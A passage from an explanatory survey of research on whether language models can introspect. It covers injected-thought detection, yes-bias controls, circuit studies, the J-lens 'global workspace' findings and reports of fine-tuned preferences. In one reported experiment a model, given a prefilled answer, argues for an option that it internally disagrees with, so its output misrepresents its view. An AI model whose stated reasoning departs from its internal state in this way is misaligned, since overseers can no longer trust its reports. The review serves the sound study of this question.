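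A person who feels sick an hour after dinner is in a similar position. Only she can feel her nausea, but she can't tell from the feeling which dish caused it. She blames the oysters because people usually do. Lederman and Mahowald also make this comparison with people, citing Nisbett and Wilson's view that we make up explanations for what we do.

Detection can be content-agnostic, in the sense that every concept triggers the same kind of signal, even if some concepts trigger it more often than others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma-3-27B, and the concept vectors themselves accounted for 44% of the variation in how often the model detected them.

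### Does the vector just make the model say yes?

A model would appear to detect injections if adding a vector made it more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They measured how an injection changed the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". A strong injection at the earliest layer raised this difference by 3.19 when the question was about injected thoughts, and by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes had a correlation of 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also attributes the whole effect in small models to a general shift towards "yes".

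However, this Llama model still favored "NO" on average after an injection. Without one, its score for "NO" was 3.96 higher than its score for "YES", and the increase of 3.19 wasn't enough to close that gap. Hahami and colleagues had counted any rise above the model's usual level as a detection. Claude, by contrast, actually said yes, and when Lindsey asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no, injections of the same strength didn't make it say yes more often. Lederman and Mahowald got similar results with their large models. The main exception among the questions that Qwen normally answered correctly was whether it had a special interest in fruits, to which it said yes 22.7% of the time under steering.

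Macar and colleagues argue against a simple version of the objection, in which a model says yes only when the injected vector v points far enough in some fixed direction w that w·v exceeds a positive threshold. Suppose A and B are the vectors for two concepts. If the model says yes to A − B, then w·(A − B) is positive, so w·(B − A) is negative and the model must say no to B − A. But Gemma reported an injection both ways for 23.3% of the pairs they tested among well-detected concepts, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

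Questions about breathing underwater are a fairly easy control, because a yes is implausible however strange the situation. Lederman and Mahowald therefore tried questions closer to the original. They showed a model a transcript in which a researcher asks *another* AI whether it detects an injected thought, and asked the model whether the other AI had received one. Meanwhile, they steered the model reading the transcript. It had no evidence about the other AI, but with injections at many layers it said yes about as often as it did about itself.

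Even at layer 30, where Qwen was much more likely to report thoughts injected into it, it said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands when the injection was strong. It also said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injected thoughts, so a general tendency to agree with strange claims explains only part of the effect at this layer.

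An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper took the gap between questions about oneself and about another AI as evidence of "direct access", but they have since lost confidence in this. The question about the other AI was in a much longer prompt, and Qwen also reported few injections when they asked it about itself in a similarly long prompt. When a short prompt asked about another AI called Chat, Qwen said yes far more often than with the long one, though often still less than when asked about itself. Lindsey didn't ask Claude about other AIs, so some of Claude's successes may also reflect a willingness to say yes in this kind of setting. Claude also named the concept in those cases, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because a steered model tends to mention the concept anyway.

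### Saying yes in order to talk about bread

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, raise a different problem, which they call causal bypassing. Researchers test whether a report depends on a state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes, but the change might affect the report by some other route. This is an obvious worry when a model is asked to name a planted concept, since a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model detects it.

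Detection seemed safe to Morris and Plunkett because bread has nothing to do with injections, so a bread vector shouldn't directly make a model claim to have received one. Derek Shiller disagreed in a comment on their post. He imagined a playwright who has bet that she can work the word "aardvark" into a play about a brain surgeon. When the surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, she has the patient answer that yes, he sees an aardvark. The patient says "yes" only so that the play can mention an aardvark. A bread vector might similarly push Claude toward mentioning bread, and "Yes, I detect an injected thought" would be a convenient way to do it. Morris and Plunkett amended their post to acknowledge that detection might not be safe.

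To test this, Lindsey let Claude talk about bread without claiming to detect a thought. The new prompt told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it did *not* detect one. Opus 4.1 still detected and named the concept in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues told models that they would be rewarded for detecting an injection but penalised for mentioning any concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates, without false alarms.

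Qwen's "apple" answers are perhaps the best reply to Shiller. If a model says "yes" so that it can talk about bread, it should then talk about bread, and Qwen usually didn't. Causal bypassing remains a good explanation of many cases where the model names the concept correctly, but it explains the "yes" poorly.

### Injected, or talked into it?

Even if models do detect something, it might only be that the situation is unusual. In the original experiment, an injection is the only unusual event, so a model doesn't need to distinguish it from anything else. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they changed only the prompt. The prompt begins with about twenty sentences telling the model, for example, that it is obsessed with sushi and that everything revolves around sushi.

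Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B distinguished injections from ordinary trials at better than chance when those were the only two answers available, but they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it tended to answer that its activations had been altered. Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

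The results with two answers are not very damaging. A model that has just read twenty sentences about its obsession with sushi might reasonably say that someone has put a thought into its mind, especially if the only other answer is that nothing has happened. The failure with three answers is more revealing, because the right answer on the gaslight trials was that the prompt was manipulative, and anyone who read it would have known that. A good self-interpreter should have found these trials easy. When it could rule out the prompt, it could have attributed any remaining strangeness to an injection. These models had both a private signal and the text to go on, but they failed to combine them.

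Singh and colleagues conclude that the models are sensitive to irregularity in general, and that there is no evidence they monitor their hidden states. This seems right for these models, but it doesn't make the signal any less private, because the text on injection trials was normal and whatever the models detected was not in it. A monitor also doesn't have to reveal where a thought came from.

### What remains when the injection stops

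Some evidence appears to contradict the claim that models don't know what they have detected. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the steering vector and asked the model about an injected thought. A transformer stores information from earlier positions for attention to use later, so any trace of the concept had to come from that stored information.

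The model's probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. These figures rose to 0.8% and 39.9% when the prompt explained how transformers can access their earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to its earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% about four layers before the end, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their large models answered no, so a model may deny an injection even when a signal of it is present inside the model.

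To find out whether the model retained the content, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked which one they had injected. They read its choice from a late layer and measured how much it revealed about the right answer with

I = Σ_{i,j} P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability that concept i was the injected one and the model chose j. If the choice is unrelated to the injection, I is 0. If it is always right, I is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The prompt about transformers raised I from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. That is about as informative as reliably narrowing nine concepts down to three.

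The content clearly survives in the activations, and an urge to say "death" can't explain why a model picks number 5 from a shuffled list. But Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept can persist without the model recognising that it does. A lingering representation of death could match the word "death" in the list, as it would if the conversation had been about funerals. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. With the prompt that gave 1.66 bits, the model did no better than chance at judging whether anything had been injected. So a model can retain the content of a planted thought without detecting that it was planted, just as Qwen3-235B can detect a planted thought but misidentify it as an apple.

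The effect of the prompt was also erratic. When asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, the model was right 68% of the time, and 84% if the prompt also contained a page of meaningless Latin. The text about transformers had helped this model, but it reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Teaching models to notice

Training makes detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and had no false alarms. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% of injections.

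The training set included random vectors, and the models learned to ignore most of them. One of the models, Gemma 2 9B, rejected 94% of random vectors that were as large as the concept vectors. It usually named the right concept even when the prompt suggested a different one. These responses are much closer to reports of a particular thought than the vague alarms that untrained models give.

However, Gemma only learned to detect vectors similar to those it was trained on. Researchers can compute a concept's vector in several ways, and the results may point in quite different directions. Gemma detected at least 64% of vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was above 0.6 (where 1 means the same direction), but almost none below that.

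Noticing the injection also didn't help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa used vectors to push Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% after it. The models could report the injection, but nothing suggests that they used this information for anything else. Singh and colleagues would look for such use in a genuine monitor. The training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

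### A private channel, but a poor one

Anomaly detection seems to be a channel that gives models some privileged access to their own states, at least compared with an observer who sees only the text. When Opus 4.1 reports a planted thought with its first words, the anomaly is only in its activations. A reader who spots a misprint also detects an anomaly, but she isn't introspecting, because everyone can see the misprint on the page. The yes-bias accounts for some of the apparent detections in open models, and perhaps in Claude too, but not for all of them.

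The access is poor, though. Suppose Opus 4.1 succeeds on 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm, and that a researcher injects a thought on half of the trials. If it reports one, the researcher can be nearly certain that it is there. If it doesn't, the probability of an injection is still

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

compared with 50% before she asked. Most of the time, then, asking the model tells her almost nothing. In the large open models, the signal also reveals little about the content, and the model fills the gap with a likely word. A single report can thus combine both hypotheses about self-knowledge, with privileged access behind "I detect a thought" and confabulation behind "about an apple".

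It is harder to say whether such a signal plays any part in ordinary conversation. Training doesn't include injected vectors, so whatever detects them must have developed for some other purpose. Detection seems to depend on the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Macar and colleagues found that before those stages, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one.

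The experiment with prefilled words suggests a more ordinary use for private information. A chatbot that checks a reply against what it was about to say can catch a user who inserts words into that reply, which would help it resist a common form of manipulation. But Lindsey had to plant the supposed intention to show that Claude was consulting it. Planting a state lets the researcher know what it is, but also makes success at detecting it weak evidence that a model can report thoughts it arrived at by itself.

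## Which internal states can reach a model's words, and by what mechanism?

When a model correctly answers "yes" to a question about an injected thought, some mechanism must turn the disturbance in its activations into that word. Two groups of researchers traced parts of this route in 2026, but they studied only thoughts they had injected. In ordinary use, a model has only the states it arrives at by itself. Evidence about those states, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, suggests that only a small part of a model's activations can affect what it says.

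### How evidence switches off a "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma-3-27B detects injected thoughts. They used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate a model's MLPs but divide the computation among many features, each of which responds to something fairly specific. They looked for features that push Gemma towards "no" when it is asked whether it detects an injected thought.

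The strongest of these features act as gates. They are very active without an injection, when Gemma responds that it detects nothing, and less active with one. For the most important gate, in layer 45 of 62, activity falls whether the researchers add a concept's vector or subtract it.

Earlier features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, inhibit the gates. Each carrier becomes more active as the activations move further in one direction. Some carriers match the injected concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to things like interjections in informal text. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each has only a small effect. If together they inhibit the gates enough, Gemma stops defaulting to "no" and reports a thought.

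To test this account, the researchers kept the injection but reset the gates to their values from runs without one. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, and Gemma then reported a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. When they disabled all the evidence carriers for the main gate, its activity roughly doubled. Changing the 200 features that push Gemma most strongly towards "yes" made almost no difference. An injection therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the push towards "no", which is further evidence against a simple bias towards "yes".

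Naming the concept depends much less on the gates. When the researchers wrote the start of Gemma's answer so that it had to name a concept, resetting the gates lowered its success rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits the finding that Qwen could detect a planted thought but misidentify it as an apple.

The gates resemble the circuit that makes Claude decline questions about unfamiliar people. In both cases the model has a default answer, and evidence inside the network switches it off. Many of Gemma's gates also respond to words in or just before negative answers to questions, so they are probably part of its ordinary mechanism for saying no. If so, the gates themselves are not specific to Gemma's own states.

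This mechanism is a side effect of training. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The model first distinguished injected trials from ordinary ones after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone didn't have this effect. Pairs on any subject produced some of the effect, and Macar and colleagues don't know why.

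Training also seems to hide the ability. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests raised its detection of fairly weak injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms.

### Whether to report, and which position

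A model's yes-or-no answer leaves doubt about what it has detected. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) sets a harder task. The prompt lists ten words with labels such as 0 to 9. The researchers either add a concept vector to the activations at one of these words or make no change, and the model must answer with the word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its earlier output as a clue.

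They then looked for the parts of the network that produce the answer, focusing on attention heads, the separate units of attention that each move their own selection of information between positions. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model names any position at all. One or two router heads in a later layer affect which position it names.

To show that these heads help cause the answer, Zou and colleagues copied the heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection. The figures below are averages over six ways of labelling the words.

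| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: names the right position | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| No injection: names a position anyway | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No injection, but gate heads copied from an injected run: names a position | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Injection: answers "none" | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Injection, but gate heads copied from a normal run: answers "none" | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |

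In the most informative test, the researchers combined gate head outputs from a run with an injection at one word with router head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the injection position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the one from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. The researchers also injected at one word and forced the router heads to attend to the token just after a different word. Llama then named that other word 70% of the time, Qwen 63% and Gemma 36%.

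The accuracies in the table are higher than they would be with ordinary concepts, because Zou and colleagues tested each model on some of the 300 concepts in its English vocabulary that it located best. The models' attention heads still have to account for the reports, but the results don't show that Gemma can locate two thirds of all planted thoughts.

The models almost never located random vectors of the same size (0% to 7% of the time with digits as labels). A rule that only checks a vector's size can't explain this. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a generic anomaly detector. That may go too far, because they hand-picked the concepts for success but used every random vector they drew. Most random directions may also have little effect on the network, so a detector that responds to unusual activity regardless of the concept could still miss them.

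The heads' sensitivity to a particular concept does seem to matter. The researchers compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The main change that the injection caused in the gate heads was only 8% to 22% larger for the well-located concepts. But the heads' queries, which determine what they attend to, were more closely aligned with that change and picked it up 20% to 80% more strongly. A large disturbance can therefore go unreported because the heads that control reporting respond to it only weakly.

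The two studies have different results about which model components matter most. In Gemma-3-27B, Macar and colleagues found no attention head that mattered much by itself, and the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect. This may be because the tasks differ. In the ten-word task, the disturbance is at one word and the answer comes later, so attention has to carry the information to the answer. In the yes-or-no task, the injection also affected the position just before the answer, where an MLP could respond to it directly.

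Zou and colleagues suggest that their circuit supports a "functional metacognitive interpretation". When they reset the gate heads but supplied the router heads with a position, the models still answered "none" in 54% to 76% of trials. So the network doesn't simply translate the location of a disturbance into a label, and Lindsey's fourth criterion rules out that kind of direct translation. But having two separate parts doesn't show that a model represents its condition as its own. A car also needs one circuit to power the dashboard and another to choose the warning light, and it has no such representation. Researchers would need evidence that the model uses the signal for something besides answering questions about the disturbance.

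### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Planted thoughts are convenient to study, but it would be more useful to know which naturally occurring states a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for representations that are ready to be put into words.

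Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it, Claude has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Suppose we want to know whether some pattern in a middle layer represents "spider". We could nudge the pattern and see which words become more likely, but in this prompt the nudge would mostly affect "eight". Over many unrelated texts, a pattern that represents spiders should mostly make the model more likely to mention spiders. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the effects of such nudges over 1,000 pieces of text:

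J_ℓ = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table that shows how much each number in the final vector changes when one changes each number in the earlier vector slightly. E means the average over texts and over pairs of positions. To read an activation, they apply

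lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the remaining layers. The function norm rescales the result, the model's own matrix W_U scores every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

For the question about legs, the list in Claude's middle layers contains "spider". The method also works on much smaller models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies it to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears at layer 21. The logit lens, an older method, omits J_ℓ and so treats early layers as if they encoded information the same way as the last layer. It shows "spider" only after layer 26.

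The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. They define the J-space as the set of activations formed by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The same neurons also carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate region of the network. The J-space part of a typical activation accounts for less than 10% of its variance.

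### A small part with most of the influence

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's words, so we would expect changing those directions to change the words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether representations outside the J-space could also change them. They made a vector for each concept with Lindsey's method and split it into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same strength.

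| What they swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

Even the 5% depended on the J-space. The part of a concept vector outside the J-space might lead later layers to recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space directions at their original values in every layer and at every position, the remaining effect fell to zero.

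The researchers found a similar difference with injected thoughts. When they injected only the J-space part of a concept's vector, Claude named the concept nearly as often as when they injected the pure J-lens direction. It rarely did so when they injected the rest of the vector, even at several times the strength. But this experiment tested only whether Claude could name a thought, not whether it could detect one, because the researchers had already written the start of its answer, in which it claimed to have detected a thought. Without an injection, Claude's most likely guess was "elephant", and the J-lens showed that "elephant" was already active while Claude was reading the question. So even a false report of an injected thought may draw on a real internal state that nobody injected.

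Attention carries J-space content from the question to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that do this most selectively. Disabling them lowered the rate at which Claude named injected concepts from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not lower it.

Claude uses the J-space to reason, as well as to hold the next few words of an answer. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Claude answered that the animal had six legs. Swapping the animals worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the "ant" direction did not itself contain the answer "six". Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the hidden step changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the hidden step did so 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the J-space was clamped.

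The method doesn't always work. A single swap of France for China can change Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as we would expect if many parts of the network use the same representation. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101.

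Most of these results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which only Anthropic can examine in this way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to Anthropic's introduction to the comments it requested from outside experts (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

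### Why Claude describes the wrong way of adding

Much of what a model does doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language a passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. The network evidently had information about the language outside the J-space, which it used to write but didn't use to answer questions about the language.

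Sometimes a model uses information that isn't in the J-space. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it tracks how many characters it has used, but no numbers appear in the J-space. If the user asks how long a line is, numbers appear there, and Claude gives the right answer. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space then changes the answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement doesn't affect where Claude breaks its lines.

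This may explain why Claude said it had carried the 1. If neither of the two paths that added 36 and 59 writes its workings into the J-space, Claude cannot report them, but the question about its method would still bring the schoolbook procedure to mind.

While the larger model Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Claude could therefore have private information about its intermediate results and might be able to report them. But it could know that it got 21 without knowing how it added 4 and 17, just as a person may know that a face looks familiar without knowing how she recognised it.

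Gurnee and colleagues haven't tested this explanation of the mismatch. If it is right, an estimate such as "about 90" should be absent from the J-space while Claude adds, or clamping it there should make no difference to the sum. Swaps worked badly for number words, which could mean that Claude calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the J-lens has the wrong directions for them.

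The line-length experiment raises the possibility that asking Claude how it adds could bring the two paths into the J-space, since Claude can retrieve the length of a line when asked. One difference is that a length is a single number with a name, while "I combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit" describes how two processes worked together. The network may never have represented that fact anywhere. If it hasn't, no improvement in its access to its own states would let it give the right answer.

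A model depends less on the J-space when it writes out its reasoning. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words Claude was about to say. Under the strongest version of this intervention, Claude failed almost every question with a hidden step, but could still classify sentences and find answers in a text. Its scores on school maths problems fell much less when it could write down the steps. The written steps contain the intermediate results, so anyone who can see the reasoning can read them.

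### How much does it resemble the brain's workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing happens in specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all these systems, so the person can talk about it, reason with it and act on it. The researchers think the J-space does many of the same jobs. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

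In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They distinguish global availability, which makes information usable for many purposes, from self-monitoring, which is gathering information about oneself and using it in one's reasoning. Self-monitoring is the one that matters for self-knowledge. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space meets the condition of global availability, but find only "preliminary signatures" of self-monitoring.

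They also stress several differences from the brain:

- Claude's J-space is spread over ordinary neurons that also carry other information. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons with long connections.
- Activity in the brain can sustain itself in loops. In a transformer, information passes through the layers once for each token, although writing tokens and reading them back creates a kind of loop.
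- People can hold about three or four items in working memory, while the J-space seemed to hold 25. Many of those overlap, however. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, about six were present at a time.
- Claude has no body, and its long-term connections don't change as a result of a conversation. Dehaene and Naccache think it therefore probably lacks a sense of being the same self over time.

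In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache also objected that nobody had shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that they expect from conscious perception. Anthropic then tested inputs that mixed the vectors for two countries. Early layers represented the mixture in proportion, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits are like those in people.

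In another experiment, on control, Claude read a description that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Claude apparently needs to have something in the J-space before it can keep from saying it.

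Dehaene and Naccache are unusually well qualified to judge the comparison, but they have a stake in it because the J-space supports their theory. Their list of missing tests may be more useful here than their verdict. They want to know whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors, and the limits of its knowledge. People can often report these things about themselves, and such reports from an AI would be especially useful.

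Gurnee and colleagues describe further limits of the J-lens. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to human readers, and those from the first third of the network are mostly noise, either because nothing reportable is there or because the lens can't read it. The researchers also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

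### A mindreader with something to read

The ISA theory also depends on a workspace. It holds that people learn their own beliefs and decisions by interpreting the workspace's contents. The J-space looks like the sort of input this kind of interpretation would need, because it consists of word-like representations that many parts of the network can use, and the model can draw on them when asked about its thoughts.

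But the J-space also contains things that, according to Carruthers, people never broadcast. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" before Claude had written any of the next line, which ended "to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", Claude also changed an earlier word, writing "morning light". The representation of "fight" seems to work like a decision about how the line will end. If Claude can draw on it directly when reporting, Claude has better access to some of its decisions than people have to theirs, according to the ISA theory.

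A defender of the theory could reply that "fight" is only a word. It could be active because Claude plans to use it, has just read it, or has been told to avoid it. Claude would still have to work out which before it could truthfully say "I'm planning to end with 'fight'". Maria had the same problem with her silent sentence about the umbrella. The J-lens can't settle this, since it doesn't show how the concepts in the list fit together. The network could mark "fight" as a plan in a way that the lens doesn't detect.

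Most J-space content is therefore better described as material for self-knowledge. "Spider" represents an animal, and Claude can use it to answer a question about legs without representing anything about itself. To report "I was thinking of a spider", Claude also needs a way to move from representing the animal to representing its own thinking. This could be a simple step like Byrne's, from "it's a spider" to "I believe that it's a spider". That step wouldn't require a monitor, but it would give Claude private information about its own thought, because "spider" doesn't appear in the conversation for anyone else to read.

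Some of the content does seem to be about thinking. When Claude copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, the J-lens showed "orange" and "lemon", but also "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". The last three words look like a second-order representation, but anyone who read the instruction could have supplied them.

When Claude was told not to think of something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that concept nearly always entered the J-space anyway. "Damn" also appeared there in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think of the same thing, and both were much rarer in the model before post-training, the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Claude seems to have registered that it had failed, although nothing in its output showed this.

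Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about this result because they haven't shown that the failure causes the "damn". The failure happened almost every time, so the "damn" might appear because Claude associates such instructions with failing. Researchers could test this by removing the forbidden concept from the J-space and seeing whether "damn" disappears too. If it does, the J-space would contain information that the prompt doesn't supply about another of Claude's states.

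A model can have such content ready to put into words and still not say it. The researchers sometimes wrote the start of Claude's answer so that it chose an option Claude had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The word "BUT" then became prominent in the J-space, much more than when the prewritten answer contained a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option it had rejected, so someone who saw only the answer would have taken it for Claude's view.

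Reports of experience also depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active directions in some of the middle layers, Claude still wrote fluently about its stream of consciousness, but in a detached, mechanical style. Equally large changes to other parts of the activations had little effect. These reports therefore have an internal cause, but it may not be an experience of Claude's, or even a state that the reports describe, because the same intervention also flattened Claude's descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years.

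## Do reports of learned preferences come from what drives the choices?

Suppose a chatbot chooses washing machines for people and reports that it cares more about noise than about price, and its choices match the report. The chatbot was trained on a lot of text about what people want from a washing machine, and this could have produced the choices and the report separately. To find out whether an accurate report comes from what drives the choices, researchers need preferences that can't be guessed from general knowledge.

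Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, generated such preferences at random. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose on behalf of 100 characters, for example picking a condo for Macbeth. Each character's options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 example choices that followed these weights but did not state them. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of most work on machine introspection, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field.

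### A taste for expensive washing machines

A character from a later version of the experiment, Kafka's Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines. The value of a machine x to him is

U(x) = Σ_i p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where p_i is his weight for attribute i, and the fraction puts each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two attributes, noise (40 to 80 decibels) and price ($400 to $1,200). Gregor's weights are −100 for noise and +60 for price, so he hates noise and likes to pay more.

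| Machine | Noise | Price | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 dB | $600 | −100 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.25 | −10 |
| B | 60 dB | $1,000 | −100 × 0.50 + 60 × 0.75 | −5 |
| C | 70 dB | $1,000 | −100 × 0.75 + 60 × 0.75 | −30 |

Gregor picks B over A, although A is quieter and cheaper. He also picks A over C. An observer who knew the formula could work out from these two choices that Gregor dislikes noise, likes high prices, and gives price at least half as much weight as noise but no more weight than noise. Further choices would narrow the range of possible weights.

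Researchers recover a model's weights in the same way. They fit

P(first option) = σ(Σ_i p̂_i · d_i)

to many choices, where d_i is the difference between the options on attribute i and p̂_i is the estimated weight. Then they ask the model in a new conversation how heavily it weighs each attribute. If it answers −90 for noise and 50 for price, it is about right. If it answers −80 and −70, it is probably describing an ordinary customer. It can't look back at its choices, because the new conversation doesn't contain any.

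Plunkett and colleagues found the following correlations across all the characters and attributes.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Taught weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights behind the choices and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, but with reports from models that had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights behind the choices and reported weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

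The third row rules out common sense as an explanation. For the last row, the researchers gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the characters and tested the models on the other half.

This extra training also improved reports about characters' preferences that nobody had taught the models, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would like. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned something more general than how to report taught preferences. This improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, though, because common sense probably shapes the models' choices for Valjean, and an outsider with the same common sense could guess the weights too.

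### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose activations and weights they could examine. They kept each network's own weights fixed and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights. Where the original network computes Wx, the adapted one computes Wx + BAx (leaving out a scaling factor), and the matrices A and B contain far fewer numbers than W.

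They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices and saved copies along the way.

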